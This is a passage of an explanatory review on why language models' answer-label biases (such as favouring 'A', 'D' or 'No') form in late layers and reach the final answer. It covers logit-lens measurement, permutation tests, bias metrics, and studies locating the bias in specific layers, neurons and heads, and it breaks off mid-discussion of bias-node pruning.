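# Why a language model's answer bias in late layers reaches its final answer

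## What answer bias is and how it is read layer by layer

Answer bias is a language model's systematic preference for one answer label, such as "A" or "Yes", that does not come from the question's content. A label is the token (the unit of text a model reads and writes) that stands for an answer. A model with an answer bias towards D picks D more often than the questions warrant. Multiple-choice tests, automated graders and yes/no safety checks all take a model's verdict from a single label, so a preference for that label can be mistaken for a judgement.

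When a model's internals are open, researchers can track how this preference forms by decoding the intermediate state after each layer into scores for A, B, C and D. The preference often appears well before the output and persists to the final answer. Explanations for this persistence differ. The model may select an answer early and keep it through the later layers. Components in the late layers, roughly the last third of the network, may add the preference themselves. The decoding may also misrepresent the intermediate states. Evaluating these explanations requires some knowledge of how a transformer, the architecture behind most current language models, produces a label.

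### From question to label

A model might be given the prompt "Which planet is closest to the Sun? A. Venus B. Mercury C. Earth D. Mars. Answer:". A tokeniser cuts this text into tokens, and the model turns each token into a vector, which is a list of numbers. The largest version of GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens and uses vectors with 1,600 entries (nostalgebraist, 2020, *interpreting GPT*).

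The running vector at each token position is the residual stream. Each layer adds something to it and passes the sum on. Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, write the step as

h_{ℓ+1} = h_ℓ + F_ℓ(h_ℓ)

where h_ℓ is the stream as it enters layer ℓ and F_ℓ(h_ℓ) is what the layer adds. Two kinds of component produce the addition. Attention heads move information between positions, so a head working at the end of the prompt can draw on what earlier layers computed at "Mercury" or at "B". The MLP (multilayer perceptron) transforms the vector at each position separately. The model predicts its answer from the last position, so whatever decides between A, B, C and D has to reach the stream there.

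After the last layer the model rescales the stream, a step called final normalisation, and multiplies it by the unembedding, a matrix W_U with one column per token in the vocabulary. The product is one logit, or raw score, per token. The softmax function turns logits z into probabilities:

p_i = exp(z_i) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

The model's answer is the label with the highest logit. For any two labels A and B, ln(p_A / p_B) = z_A − z_B, so the probabilities depend only on the differences between logits and stay the same if every logit shifts by the same amount.

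"The logit for A" is ambiguous because most vocabularies contain both "A" and "A" with a space in front. Choi, Xu and colleagues (2025) add the two logits in *Mitigating Selection Bias with Node Pruning and Auxiliary Options*, while Bhatt and Ivanova (2026) add the two probabilities in *RBCorr*. The results can differ because adding logits amounts to multiplying probabilities, so a variant that the model would almost never write can still change the total. The prompt's format also matters. In *Unexplored flaws in multiple-choice VQA make benchmarking unreliable*, a study of models that answer questions about images, Rosenthal, Schmidt and colleagues (2025) found that some tokenisers split "(A)" into "(A" and ")", so the bare token "A" never occurs in the prompt. Several of the models lost accuracy in such formats.

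### The logit lens and the label gap

The logit lens, which nostalgebraist introduced, decodes an intermediate layer with the model's own output machinery. The procedure is short. Run the model on the prompt, take the residual stream at the last position after some layer, skip every remaining layer, and apply the final normalisation and the unembedding directly:

LogitLens(h_ℓ) = LayerNorm[h_ℓ] W_U

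LayerNorm is the usual form of normalisation. The model's real output follows the same formula, except that the brackets also contain everything the remaining layers add. As Belrose and colleagues point out, the lens sets those additions to zero. It therefore gives the scores the model would produce if it stopped at that layer.

In GPT-2, the decoded predictions were nonsense in some very early layers, then became words of roughly the right kind, and then guesses close to the final output, often long before the last layer. This need not have worked, because a network could rotate its vectors at every layer and compute the same answers while leaving the middle layers unreadable. nostalgebraist suggests that the additive stream makes this less likely, since a layer that adds only a little leaves the rest of the vector unchanged. The lens fails on some models and can introduce its own bias toward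 certain tokens, and the third view starts from these problems.

For answer bias the quantity to follow is the label gap, the lens logit of one label minus that of another:

g_ℓ(D, B) = LogitLens(h_ℓ)[D] − LogitLens(h_ℓ)[B] = LayerNorm[h_ℓ] · (w_D − w_B)

Here w_D and w_B are the columns of the unembedding for the two labels. The second form shows that a single fixed direction separates D from B, and each layer's addition pushes the stream along that direction or against it (normalisation also rescales the result). After the last layer, the lens has no layers left to skip, so the gap is the model's actual log-odds. Suppose the gap in the planet question is 0.5 at layer 20, 2.0 at layer 28 and 1.2 at the output. The late layers widened D's lead and then reduced it, and the model gives D about 3.3 times the probability of B, the right answer.

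A gap from one question doesn't establish a bias, though. The model may have taken Mars for the innermost planet.

### Position, label and content

A model that answers D to the planet question may favour what the option says (the content), the letter D (the label) or the last line of the list (the position). A single prompt is not enough to distinguish these. A permutation test repeats the question with the options in other orders. In the four orders below, each planet appears once with each letter and once on each line, and each letter appears once on each line. The three right-hand columns show the answers of a model that always picks Mercury, one that always picks D, and one that always picks the last line.

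| Order | Line 1 | Line 2 | Line 3 | Line 4 | Mercury | Label D | Last line |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A. Venus | B. Mercury | C. Earth | D. Mars | B | D | D |
| 2 | B. Earth | A. Mars | D. Venus | C. Mercury | C | D | C |
| 3 | C. Mars | D. Earth | A. Mercury | B. Venus | A | D | B |
| 4 | D. Mercury | C. Venus | B. Mars | A. Earth | D | D | A |

In order 1, the last two models give the same answer, but across all four orders the three models show different patterns. Each of the two biased models is right once, by luck. A model that consistently chose Mars, whatever its letter, would answer D, A, C, B, which is wrong every time but shows no answer bias.

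In real models, an option's text, letter and line all affect its score. If these effects add in the logits, so that the score is c(text) + a(letter) + p(line), then averaging over the four orders isolates the letter's effect. Each letter's average includes every text and every line once, so those terms cancel when one average is subtracted from another, and the average gap between D and B is a(D) − a(B). The same averaging works on the label gap at an intermediate layer, to the extent that the effects also add there.

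Most studies run a simpler version in which the letters stay in alphabetical order and only the texts move. In *PageRecall* (2026), for example, a study of question answering over scientific papers, the system chose A, B, C and D 8, 8, 12 and 22 times over 50 questions. Asking each question with the texts in their original order, reversed and rotated, and then taking a majority vote, raised accuracy on a development set from 0.854 to 0.902, a gain that came from two changed answers. This method separates the effect of content from the effects of letter and position, but it cannot distinguish a preference for the letter D from a preference for the last position, because D is always last.

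Another way is to remove the letters, as Nowak, Cadet and Chin (2026) did in *ABCD* by putting a dash before every option and asking for the answer's full text. They also treat few-shot examples, the solved questions that often precede the real one in a prompt, as a separate source of bias. To measure it, they wrote 1,000 questions out of random words and assigned each a "correct" option at random, so chance accuracy is about 25%. They then moved the correct option to the same position in every test question and all five examples. With letters as labels, none of 13 models averaged below 40%, and some had medians above 95%, because they picked up the pattern in the examples. Dashes and full-text answers brought several models close to chance, though some still had medians around 50%. Part of a model's apparent preference for a label can therefore come from the prompt.

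Yes/no questions need a further distinction, because "No" is both a word and a rejection. Song, Yu and Yoon (2025), in *A Multifaceted Analysis of Negative Bias in Large Language Models*, give a preference for the word itself, whatever it means in context, the name format-level negative bias. Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, separates the parts by asking about the same moral dilemma as "do you approve?" and "do you oppose?", with "yes" listed first in half the prompts and "no" first in the other half. Write d_yf for the measured pull towards "yes" in the first half and d_nf for the pull in the second. Then

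word = (d_yf + d_nf) / 2  and  position = (d_yf − d_nf) / 2

With reasoning off, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a word term of −0.70 and a position term of −0.21, on a scale from −1 to +1, meaning it favoured the word "no" and, to a lesser extent, whichever option came last. GPT-5.6-Luna, also with reasoning off, had a word term near zero, but it still favoured the affirmative verdict by 0.42 when Huang switched to A/B labels and balanced letter, order and phrasing. A yes/no test can therefore look balanced even when the model favours one verdict.

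### Measuring the preference

Overall accuracy hides answer bias because it pools the questions where the bias helps with those where it hurts. In *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (Hasan, Greff and Grissom, 2026), Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model, nearly always answered "Yes" to yes/no questions. It was right about 94% of the time when the correct answer was "Yes" and 9.5% of the time when it was "No", but its overall accuracy of 54.8% could be mistaken for weak but real ability. Hasan and colleagues therefore report the lower of the two accuracies, which they call the competence floor. A model that always gives the same answer scores 0 on it, and one that guesses at random scores about 0.5.

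The simplest measure of the bias itself is the share of each label, q_i, the number of times the model chose label i divided by the number of questions. In the *PageRecall* case the shares are 0.16, 0.16, 0.24 and 0.44. To reduce them to one number, compare them with p_i, the share of questions whose right answer carries label i. Bhatt and Ivanova use the total variation distance:

TVD = ½ Σ_i |p_i − q_i|

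If the right answers in *PageRecall* were evenly spread, which its authors think plausible, the distance is 0.19. That means 19% of the answers would have to change label for the shares to match. Choi and colleagues propose the choice Kullback–Leibler divergence instead:

CKLD = Σ_i p_i ln(p_i / q_i)

This comes to about 0.09 for the same counts. CKLD is zero when the shares match, rises sharply when the model underuses a label, and is infinite if the model never uses a label that is sometimes right. For example, Bhatt and Ivanova found that Llama 3.1 8B never answered "2" on three-way questions about whether one sentence follows from another. Total variation distance stays finite in such cases, and was about 0.33 in this one.

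A third measure starts from accuracy, split by label. Let s_i be the accuracy on questions whose right answer carries label i, s̄ the mean of these accuracies and k the number of labels. The relative standard deviation is

RSD = √( (1/k) Σ_i (s_i − s̄)² ) / s̄

The measures can disagree because CKLD and TVD count choices regardless of whether they were correct. When Choi and colleagues had Mistral-7B, an older model, reason step by step on a set of school science questions, its RSD rose from 0.156 to 0.510 while its CKLD fell from 0.040 to 0.021. A single figure for "bias" therefore means little unless the measure is named. None of the measures distinguishes a preference for a letter from a preference for a position, which still requires a fuller permutation test.

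### How common the bias is now

The broadest recent figures for option labels come from *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026). They tested each model four times on MMLU, a standard exam-style benchmark in 57 subjects, with the right answer always at A in the first run, always at B in the second, and so on. The table gives the difference between each model's highest and lowest accuracy across the four runs, in percentage points. The models ran without their built-in reasoning modes and saw no worked examples.

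| Model | Direct answer | "Let's think step by step" |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 15.3 | 5.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 6.6 | 5.0 |
| Qwen3-32B | 7.8 | 2.9 |
| Qwen3-235B | 12.1 | 2.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 1.6 | 3.4 |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 8.1 | 1.5 |
| GPT-5.2 | 3.6 | 3.6 |

Li and colleagues conclude that larger models are markedly less biased. The direct-answer column supports this only loosely, since Qwen3-235B has nearly twice the gap of Qwen3-8B. Written reasoning reduces bias more reliably than model size does, at least in English. In Chinese, GPT-5.2 had a gap of 20.8 points even with the step-by-step prompt. The letters stayed in alphabetical order throughout, so these gaps combine bias toward a letter with bias toward a position.

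The bias is easier to find in yes/no questions. Bhatt and Ivanova tested 12 open-weight models from the Falcon3, Gemma3 and Llama 3.1 families. All of them leaned moderately towards "No", while their answers to multiple-choice questions were spread fairly evenly over A to D. Llama 3.1 8B had a total variation distance of 0.410 on one set of reading questions and at most 0.146 on MMLU. *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (Braun, 2025) had found the same lean in somewhat older models, whether "no" meant agreeing or disagreeing. Replacing neutral A/B labels with yes and no in English raised the number of "no"-equivalent answers by 31% to 203%, depending on the model.

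The direction of the bias varies between models. Among the 29 models that Hasan and colleagues tested with reasoning off or at its lowest setting, DeepSeek-R1-14B leaned strongly towards "Yes", Claude Sonnet 4.6 slightly towards "Yes", and Claude Opus 4.7 moderately towards "No". Only 9 of the 29 had a competence floor above 0.5. Awkward wording explains some of the failures, since even the strongest models failed on questions of the form "does it not follow that...?" But leaving out every negated question raises the count only to 10.

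## The view that the answer is settled earlier and carried forward

On this view, the model has fixed its answer by some middle layer, including any preference for a label, and the later layers pass it along. The view is attractive because it needs no special mechanism late in the network, since a preference present at layer 20 should persist to the output unless something removes it.

### Why a preference persists by default

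Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) write in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* that information, once a layer has added it to the residual stream, persists "unless another layer actively deletes it". Adding up the steps from layer ℓ onwards, the final state of a network with L layers is

h_L = h_ℓ + F_ℓ(h_ℓ) + F_{ℓ+1}(h_{ℓ+1}) + … + F_{L−1}(h_{L−1})

To become a label gap, this state has to pass through the final normalisation. Normalisation divides the vector by a measure of its own size, s, and everything else it does is the same for every input, so the fixed parts can be merged with the unembedding. Write u for the direction that separates D from B after this merging, and c for the constant that comes from the normalisation's learned offset (many recent models have no offset, which makes c zero). The output gap is then u · h_L / s_L + c, and substituting the sum for h_L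 gives

g_L = (u · h_ℓ / s_L + c) + Σ_{j=ℓ}^{L−1} u · F_j(h_j) / s_L

The term in brackets is the label gap at layer ℓ, measured with the output's normalisation. Each term in the sum is how much one later layer widens or narrows that gap.

In the planet question, D led B by 2.0 at layer 28. If three layers remain and add +0.5, −0.3 and −1.0 to that gap, it goes from 2.0 to 2.5, then 2.2, then 1.2. The model still answers D, although the late layers removed 40% of its lead. B would win only if their additions totaled less than −2.0. Persistence is the default in the sense that the leading answer stays ahead when later layers leave the gap unchanged or shrink it too little to reverse it.

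The sum is exact, but it doesn't show what caused each term, and finding that out requires an intervention. Each F_j depends on the state that enters layer j, so a later layer may add +0.5 for D because D was already ahead. Deleting the early preference could then change the later terms too.

Normalisation complicates the comparison between layers because the logit lens at layer ℓ divides by the size of the stream at that layer, s_ℓ, while the output divides by s_L. With c at zero, a lens gap at layer ℓ contributes only s_ℓ / s_L times its value to the output. StefanHex and TurnTrout (2023), in *Residual stream norms grow exponentially over the forward pass*, found that the stream in GPT-2 XL grows by about 4.5% per layer through most of the network. Over ten layers that is a factor of 1.55, so a lens gap of 2.0 would shrink to about 1.3 even if those layers added nothing to it. A shrinking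 lens gap therefore doesn't show that the later layers are correcting anything. But dividing by a positive number can't turn a lead for D into a lead for B, so (with c at zero) only a later addition can change which of the two is ahead.

Growth also makes it harder for later layers to reverse what earlier ones did. Each layer receives a normalised copy of the stream, and as *Scaling Adaptive Depth with Norm-Agnostic Residual Networks* (2026) points out, this copy no longer contains the stream's size. To cancel an earlier addition, a layer has to write its negative at the right strength, which it cannot read directly. StefanHex and TurnTrout suspect that streams grow because it is easier to drown out an old feature with larger new ones than to cancel it. They also found models in which the stream shrinks at some layers, so some networks seem able to cancel features to some degree.

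Measurements on a larger model fit the view that late layers mostly preserve an answer settled earlier. In *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025) ran ten maths problems through Llama 3.1 70B and compared each layer's addition with the residual stream it was added to. The additions are relatively large in the first half of the network and drop sharply around the middle. At about the same depth, their direction changes. In much of the first half they tend to oppose what is already in the stream, whereas in the second half they tend to align with it and so strengthen existing features. From that point on, the logit lens predictions also get steadily closer to the final prediction. The last few layers are an exception, because their additions grow again.

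It is less clear how far this applies to answer labels. The gap between D and B depends on a single direction among thousands, and an addition can be small relative to the whole residual stream but large along that direction. Csordás and colleagues found that skipping a late layer disturbs the current prediction about as much as skipping an early one.

Later layers do sometimes delete what earlier layers wrote. *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution* (2023) describes a four-layer model in which one attention head in the first layer writes a vector and six heads in the third layer remove about 90% of it. When the researchers hid the first head's output from the third layer's heads, most of the removal stopped, so the later heads were responding to what the earlier one had written. A network could in principle learn to remove a label preference in the same way.

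### The Hard Decision Layer

In *The Hard Decision Layer*, Aravindan and Kejriwal (2026) provide the most direct evidence that answers settle before the output. They tested four instruction-tuned models with 2 to 8 billion parameters on four multiple-choice datasets: CommonsenseQA (everyday knowledge), QASC (school science that requires combining facts), MMLU-Pro (a harder version of MMLU) and SuperGPQA (graduate-level questions). They drew 100 questions from each dataset and cut every question to four options. The models had to answer with a letter, without writing out any reasoning first.

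At every layer, Aravindan and Kejriwal applied the logit lens at the last position and ranked the four labels from 1 to 4 by their logits. They then picked out the label that the model eventually chose on each question and averaged its rank over all questions. If the early layers held no information about the eventual choice, this average would be about 2.5. If every question were already settled, it would be 1. The hard decision layer is the layer at which the average falls most in a single step. (The printed formula picks out the largest rise instead. The prose and the results both describe a fall, so the sign looks like a slip.)

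The layer sat at 56% to 80% of the network's depth, depending on the model. The table shows the results on CommonsenseQA.

| Model | Hard decision layer | Average rank of the eventual answer, layer before → at the layer | Accuracy, before → at the layer → output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 18 of 32 (56%) | 2.54 → 1.52 | 0.24 → 0.63 → 0.80 |
| Mistral-7B | 20 of 32 (62.5%) | 1.97 → 1.36 | 0.45 → 0.68 → 0.76 |
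| Qwen3-4B | 25 of 36 (69%) | 2.42 → 1.01 | 0.26 → 0.87 → 0.86 |
| Granite-3.3-2B | 32 of 40 (80%) | 2.45 → 1.73 | 0.30 → 0.56 → 0.72 |

Qwen is the showpiece. One layer earlier, the label it would eventually choose was ranked little better than at random. At layer 25 that label was in first place on 99 of the 100 questions, and accuracy had gone from chance to its final level. The remaining 11 layers changed almost nothing. (The study's captions disagree on whether the first two accuracies are values for single layers or averages over many, but for Qwen the conclusion is the same either way.)

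The layer's position also did not change when Aravindan and Kejriwal offered three or five options instead of four, or when they replaced the letters with numerals. In nearly every case, it also did not change after fine-tuning on 8,000 to 10,000 further questions.

The word "hard" describes the other three models less well. On MMLU-Pro, the average rank of Llama's eventual answer was still 1.97 at the hard decision layer, so another label ranked higher on at least a third of the questions. Llama's accuracy rose by 0.14 to 0.17 after that layer on three of the four datasets, and Granite's rose by 0.16 on two. Fine-tuning made Llama's late gains larger. On MMLU-Pro, the fine-tuned version's accuracy rose from 0.40 at the layer to 0.65 at the output. Even Qwen's accuracy rose by 0.20 after the layer when the labels were Roman numerals.

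The oddest result is on SuperGPQA, where Llama's hard decision layer moved from 18 to 23 and its accuracy fell from 0.41 at that layer to 0.32 at the output. With 100 questions, part of the drop could be noise, but it hints that late layers can make an answer worse as well as better. Aravindan and Kejriwal suggest that developers could prune the layers after the hard decision layer without losing performance on multiple-choice tasks. Their results support this for Qwen with ordinary labels but are evidence against it for Llama.

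An average rank can also stay steady while the ranks on individual questions change. If the eventual answer drops out of first place on ten questions and moves into first place on ten others, the average may not change. In *Looking Beyond The Top-1*, Lioubashevski, Schlank and colleagues (2024) use a stricter criterion, the saturation layer, which is the layer after which the top token for a given input never changes. Finding this layer for each question would show how many answers were final by layer 18 or 25.

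Stable rankings could also occur if the later layers work out the answer again from the prompt and arrive at the same label. An experiment in *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* provides evidence against this, at least for Pythia-6.9B, an older model from 2023. Gupta, Yeung and colleagues (2025) had the model label the sentiment of a sentence as "positive" or "negative". They copied its state at the answer position and pasted it, at the same layer, into a run on an MMLU question. When they pasted it into an early layer, the model still answered A, B, C or D. When they pasted it past a certain depth, the model answered "positive" or "negative". The later layers carried the pasted answer forward even though they still had access to the MMLU question at the earlier positions.

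### Deciding on an option and binding it to a letter

"Settled earlier" can mean in an earlier layer or at an earlier token, before the model reaches the position where it has to answer. The sum over layers describes only the last position. If the model settles its answer while processing the options, attention heads have to carry that answer to the last position, where it would appear as a sudden jump in the label gap. The hard decision layer could be the layer where the answer arrives.

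Wong, Nouwen and Gatt (2026), in *When Models Decide and When They Bind*, looked for decisions of this kind. They separate choosing an option from binding it, which means working out which letter labels it. They tested Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-8B on 2,365 school science questions from the ARC-Easy dataset and 100 trivial questions that state an object's colour and then ask for it.

They began with linear probes, simple classifiers trained to read information off the residual stream. One probe was trained to predict the winning option from the state at the line break after the last option, or at the tokens of the "Answer: (" that follows. It succeeded in the middle layers at the line break, before the model had reached the word "Answer", but only in later layers at the answer tokens.

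To find out what information the probe was using, Wong and colleagues shuffled the letters, left the option texts in their original order, and reused the probe without retraining it. At the line break, the probe could no longer predict the correct letter at any layer, but it could still predict the correct option's position in the list. Near the answer, it could predict the letter but not the position. The models seem to store something like "the third option" first and convert it to "C" later.

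A probe can pick up information that the model never uses, so Wong and colleagues also intervened. They took pairs of prompts with different correct letters, either because the letters had moved or because the texts had, and copied parts of the state from a clean prompt into its altered partner. They scored each edit by the share of the clean answer's logit that it restored:

faithfulness = (ℓ_patched − ℓ_altered) / (ℓ_clean − ℓ_altered)

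Here ℓ is the logit of the clean prompt's answer letter. A score of 0 means the edit did not change the logit, and 1 means the edit fully restored it.

In the first set of edits, they changed the stream at the line break after each option, along a single direction that marks whether the option is correct. When they matched options by letter, the edit scored 0.87 and 0.75 in Llama for the two kinds of pair, and 0.45 and 0.38 in Qwen. When they matched options by text, it scored about zero or below, because an option with the same text is equally correct in both prompts and there was hardly anything to change. The letter-matched scores show that marking a wrong option as correct while the model is still reading the list pushes the final answer towards that option's letter, which is good causal evidence for an early decision.

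Other edits suggest that deciding and binding are less cleanly separated. When only the letters had moved, copying the whole state at the line break to the option with the same text scored 1.02 in Llama and 0.76 in Qwen. Because the text was the same, the copied state must have carried its old letter in some form, well before the answer. When Wong and colleagues edited the directions used by the probe for the overall winner, the edit had almost no effect at the line break after the last option or at the word "Answer". It took full effect only at the opening bracket just before the letter. The winner that the probe finds earlier may be a by-product, or the model may draw on several positions at once, so that changing one of them isn't enough.

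The evidence covers two small models and one prompt format, and Wong and colleagues state that they did not evaluate known multiple-choice biases.

### Whether a bias is carried along with the answer

These results all concern answers. To explain answer bias, the view also requires that the preference for a label was already in the answer when it settled, and stable rankings don't establish this. Suppose a model sees the same question twice, with the texts of options B and D swapped the second time, and its label gaps between D and B are as follows.

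| | Gap at layer 28 | Added by later layers | Gap at output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answer at D | +3.0 | +0.8 | +3.8 |
| Right answer at B | −3.0 | +0.8 | −2.2 |
| Average | 0 | +0.8 | +0.8 |

The model chooses the right answer both times, and the ranking of the two labels never changes after layer 28. But the average gap, which remains once the content cancels, is zero at layer 28 and +0.8 at the output, so the late layers added the whole preference for D. Someone who looked only at rankings would wrongly conclude that everything was settled by layer 28. On a closer question, with a content gap of only 0.5, the same +0.8 would change the answer. The late layers could also remove an early preference without changing any ranking, if the average gap were +0.8 at layer 28 and zero at the output.

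The Hard Decision Layer study is exposed to this problem because it groups labels by whether they won. The line that drops to rank 1 follows the winning label on each question, which may be A on one and C on the next. A model that always finds the right content and a model that switches to "A" at layer 25 whatever the question would both produce that line. Accuracy can distinguish the two, and Qwen's 0.87 on CommonsenseQA shows that the choice at layer 25 mostly reflects content, but it doesn't show whether a smaller preference for some letter is also present. Accuracy near 25% in the earlier layers doesn't rule out a preference there either, since a model that always ranks A first would score 25% on a balanced set. Aravindan and Kejriwal recorded the logit of every label at every layer but did not report how often each letter ranked first.

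Gupta and colleagues did track individual labels, using the tuned lens, a version of the logit lens with a trained correction for each layer. In Pythia-6.9B they found a lean towards "A" in the middle layers on MMLU, and on the sentiment task "positive" was the default, on average, until the last layer. Label preferences can therefore be visible well before the output, as the view requires, but these results don't show that the preferences persist to the output. On MMLU the model kept switching its top label in the later layers, and on the sentiment task it seems to have dropped its default at the very end. Without a permutation test, the lean towards "A" could also be a preference for whichever option is listed first.

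The results of Wong and colleagues suggest that a preference for the last line and a preference for the letter D may have different origins. If a model first picks a place in the list and only later finds the letter, the preference for the last line could enter with the decision, which would fit this view well. The preference for D could enter late in the network, when the model binds the option it has chosen to a letter.

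The sum over layers holds for every question and every order of the options, so it also holds for their averages. The average gap at the output therefore equals the average gap at layer ℓ, on the output's scale, plus the average of what each later layer adds. The bias is carried forward, as the view claims, to the extent that the average gap at layer ℓ accounts for the total. A positive result in Granite would need careful wording, because the model's hard decision layer is the 32nd of 40, and an answer that settles there has settled in the late layers.

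## The view that late components write the preference

On the second view, answer bias usually arises because particular MLPs or attention heads near the end of the network raise one label's score whatever the question. For example, if the average label gap is zero at layer 28 and +0.8 at the output, the layers after 28 have added 0.8. This bias reaches the answer because few layers remain to undo it. Researchers can check the claim for each component, since each layer's term in the sum over layers splits into terms for individual components.

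### How one component raises one label

An MLP computes a list of coefficients from the state it receives, multiplies each coefficient by a fixed vector stored in its weights, and adds up the results:

MLP(h) = Σ_n k_n(h) v_n

One coefficient and its vector make up a neuron, and v_n is the neuron's value vector. The coefficients change with the prompt, while the value vectors stay the same once training ends. An attention head produces a different kind of sum, taken over the positions in the prompt:

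r = Σ_j a_j W_OV x_j

Here x_j is the state at position j, a_j is the share of attention the head gives that position, and W_OV is a fixed matrix that determines what the head copies from there. A head can therefore favour a label by attending too much to one option or by copying one option's label more strongly than the others.

If u is the direction that separates D from B and s_L is the size of the final state, a neuron adds k_n (u · v_n) / s_L to D's lead and a head adds u · r / s_L. In the planet question, one late layer added 0.5 to that lead. A neuron in that layer with a coefficient k_n of 4 and a u · v_n / s_L of 0.1 would have supplied 0.4 of the 0.5. This alone doesn't show bias, because the coefficient might be high only when the model thinks Mars is the answer. Averaging the neuron's contribution over balanced orders of the options removes the part that depends on the options'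 content, as it did for the label gap. The remainder divided by the average gap at the output is the neuron's share of the bias. If the average contribution is 0.4 and the average gap is 0.8, the share is half. Shares can exceed 100%, because other components may reduce the gap.

As with whole layers, a neuron's large share of the preference doesn't show where the preference began, because the neuron may be responding to an earlier lead. Changing the neuron and measuring the output shows whether the neuron matters, but finding out whether it acts independently of the earlier preference requires removing that preference and measuring how the neuron responds.

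### GPT-2's preference for "A"

Li and Gao (2025), in *Anchored Answers*, looked for such components in all four sizes of GPT-2, a 2019 model with 124 million to 1.5 billion parameters. They used five multiple-choice tasks with two to five options and no worked examples, and kept only questions whose right answer was not A, so that every "A" was an error. GPT-2 does well on two of the tasks as plain text (completing a sentence with the right name, and completing a span of years with a later year), but fails them when the same problems are given with lettered options.

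The table shows how often each model answered "A", the MLP layers (numbered from 0) that pushed hardest towards "A", and some of the tokens that a main value vector in those layers promotes.

| Model | Layers | Wrong "A" answers, by task | Strongest MLP layers | Tokens promoted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 12 | 32–63% | 9 | The, This, A, There, It |
| GPT-2 Medium | 24 | 82–97% | 20 | a, an, another, something |
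| GPT-2 Large | 36 | 98–100% | 34 | A, An, Aires, Ae |
| GPT-2 XL | 48 | 17–98% | 37, 38, 44 | A, a, AIN, aic |

To find the layers, Li and Gao decoded each MLP's output on its own with the logit lens and subtracted the right label's logit from the logit for "A". The layers with the largest differences all lie in roughly the last quarter of the network. In the last one or two layers of every model, the MLPs' outputs gave the right label a higher logit than "A", but the difference was too small to reverse the lead "A" had gained in earlier layers.

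The measurement barely reflects the size of each component's contribution because the formula, as printed, normalises the component's output before applying the unembedding. Normalisation rescales any vector to a standard size, so a tiny addition and a huge one get about the same score if they point the same way. For a single neuron, the size of the coefficient cancels out. The scores show which label a component favours, but they don't add up to the output gap and can't be read as shares of it. Li and Gao do account for size when they select neurons. They rank the neurons in a layer by |k_n| ‖v_n‖, the length of what each one adds, and look for a preference for "A" only among the top ten.

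In their full map of GPT-2 Small, the preference for "A" also appears less concentrated in late layers than the MLP results suggest. The map includes every attention head and MLP whose score for "A" exceeds the right label's by more than 4. The MLP in layer 9 passed this threshold in 99.7% of cases, and the MLP in the last layer never did. One attention head in layer 5, halfway through the network, passed it in every case, and a head in the last layer passed it in 95% of cases.

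#### A letter or a word

Li and Gao conclude that the value vectors store a bias from pretraining that appears when the prompt is a multiple-choice question. But some of these vectors may just promote ways to start a sentence, since "A" is also an English word and the vectors in GPT-2 Small and Medium mostly promote articles and words that open a sentence. In one of the paper's examples, GPT-2 Small gives "A" a probability of 17%, followed by "The", "On" and "I", while the right label, B, ranks 20th with 0.9%. A model about to write a sentence after "Answer:" would produce much the same list. The vectors in Large and XL look more like a preference for the letter, since they also promote "Aires" and "AIN".

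Li and Gao also built questions from random characters and random words. The preference for "A" persisted, most clearly in the two largest models, which shows that it doesn't depend on the content of the question. This test can't show whether the models prefer "A" as an option letter or as a word, because a tendency to start answers with the word "A" wouldn't depend on the content either. Relabelling the options as P, Q, R and S would help, since a model that still answered "A" would be writing the word.

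#### What the edit shows

Li and Gao then edited one value vector at a time and ran the same questions again. The edit is

v ← v − w_A + 8 w_correct

where w_A and w_correct are the unembedding columns for "A" and for the right label. The results look spectacular. Editing a single vector in GPT-2 Small gave 100% accuracy on all five tasks. Editing one in Large gave 97% to 100%, and Medium ranged from 27% to 99%.

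These figures are weak evidence about where the bias comes from, because the edit writes the right answer into the network at eight times the strength with which it removes "A". The right answer to the logic puzzles was B half the time and C the other half, so a fixed change would push the same label on both halves. A model with 124 million parameters still got a perfect score on them, so the edit presumably changed with the question. Li and Gao report similar accuracy on a held-out tenth of the questions without access to the right answers, which is hard to reconcile with a formula that contains the right label. They also tested the edit only on questions where the model had wrongly answered "A", so the figures don't show how it affects other questions.

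The edit does show that one late vector can decide the answer. Only the version that subtracts the push towards "A" without replacing it is useful as evidence about the cause.

The change was small, but it moderately worsened performance on other tasks. Perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts ordinary text, rose by 5% to 9% on a set of Wikipedia articles, and scores for summarising news fell by 7% to 10%. Part of this decline may come from the added labels, and part from disrupting the vector's normal function, if that includes controlling when the model writes "A" as a word.

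Attention heads seem to matter less in GPT-2. In two late heads of GPT-2 Small, the final position attended more to the letter A than to the right letter. Li and Gao swapped those two weights in the heads they had identified, which again requires knowing the answer. The swap in one head of GPT-2 Medium brought accuracy to 92% on the name task but to under 2% on CommonsenseQA. With the swap in two heads of GPT-2 XL, accuracy never exceeded 13%.

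### Pruning the output matrix in newer models

GPT-2 is small and poor at multiple choice, so its failures may not carry over to other models. Choi and colleagues studied three later models of 7 to 8 billion parameters that do choose among the labels. On ARC-Challenge, the harder part of a set of school science questions, Llama-3-8B leaned towards D and Bloomz towards A. They report that the bias is concentrated in the final layers, and remove part of it by setting some weights to zero (pruning).

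Their method, Bias Node Pruning, starts from a bias vector. They ran the same question with its options in different orders, sorted the runs into right and wrong answers, and subtracted one average state from the other:

b_x = mean(z | wrong) − mean(z | right)

Choi and colleagues averaged b_x over 32 questions, using only those with one to two times as many right runs as wrong ones. They computed this vector at every layer and at the last 50 token positions, and it was longest in the final layers. They take its length as a measure of how much bias is present.

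That inference is weak for two reasons. First, the vector contains only what differs between the wrong runs and the right ones. If a late neuron adds the same push towards D in every run, that push is a label preference, but it appears in both averages and the subtraction removes it completely. Now suppose a model answers correctly in the 12 orders where the right text stands at C or D, and answers D in the other 12. All the wrong runs end in D, while half the right runs end in C and half in D. The difference points from C towards D at half strength, so it contains some of the preference. It also contains everything else that separates the two groups, such as where the right text stood and how sure the model was.

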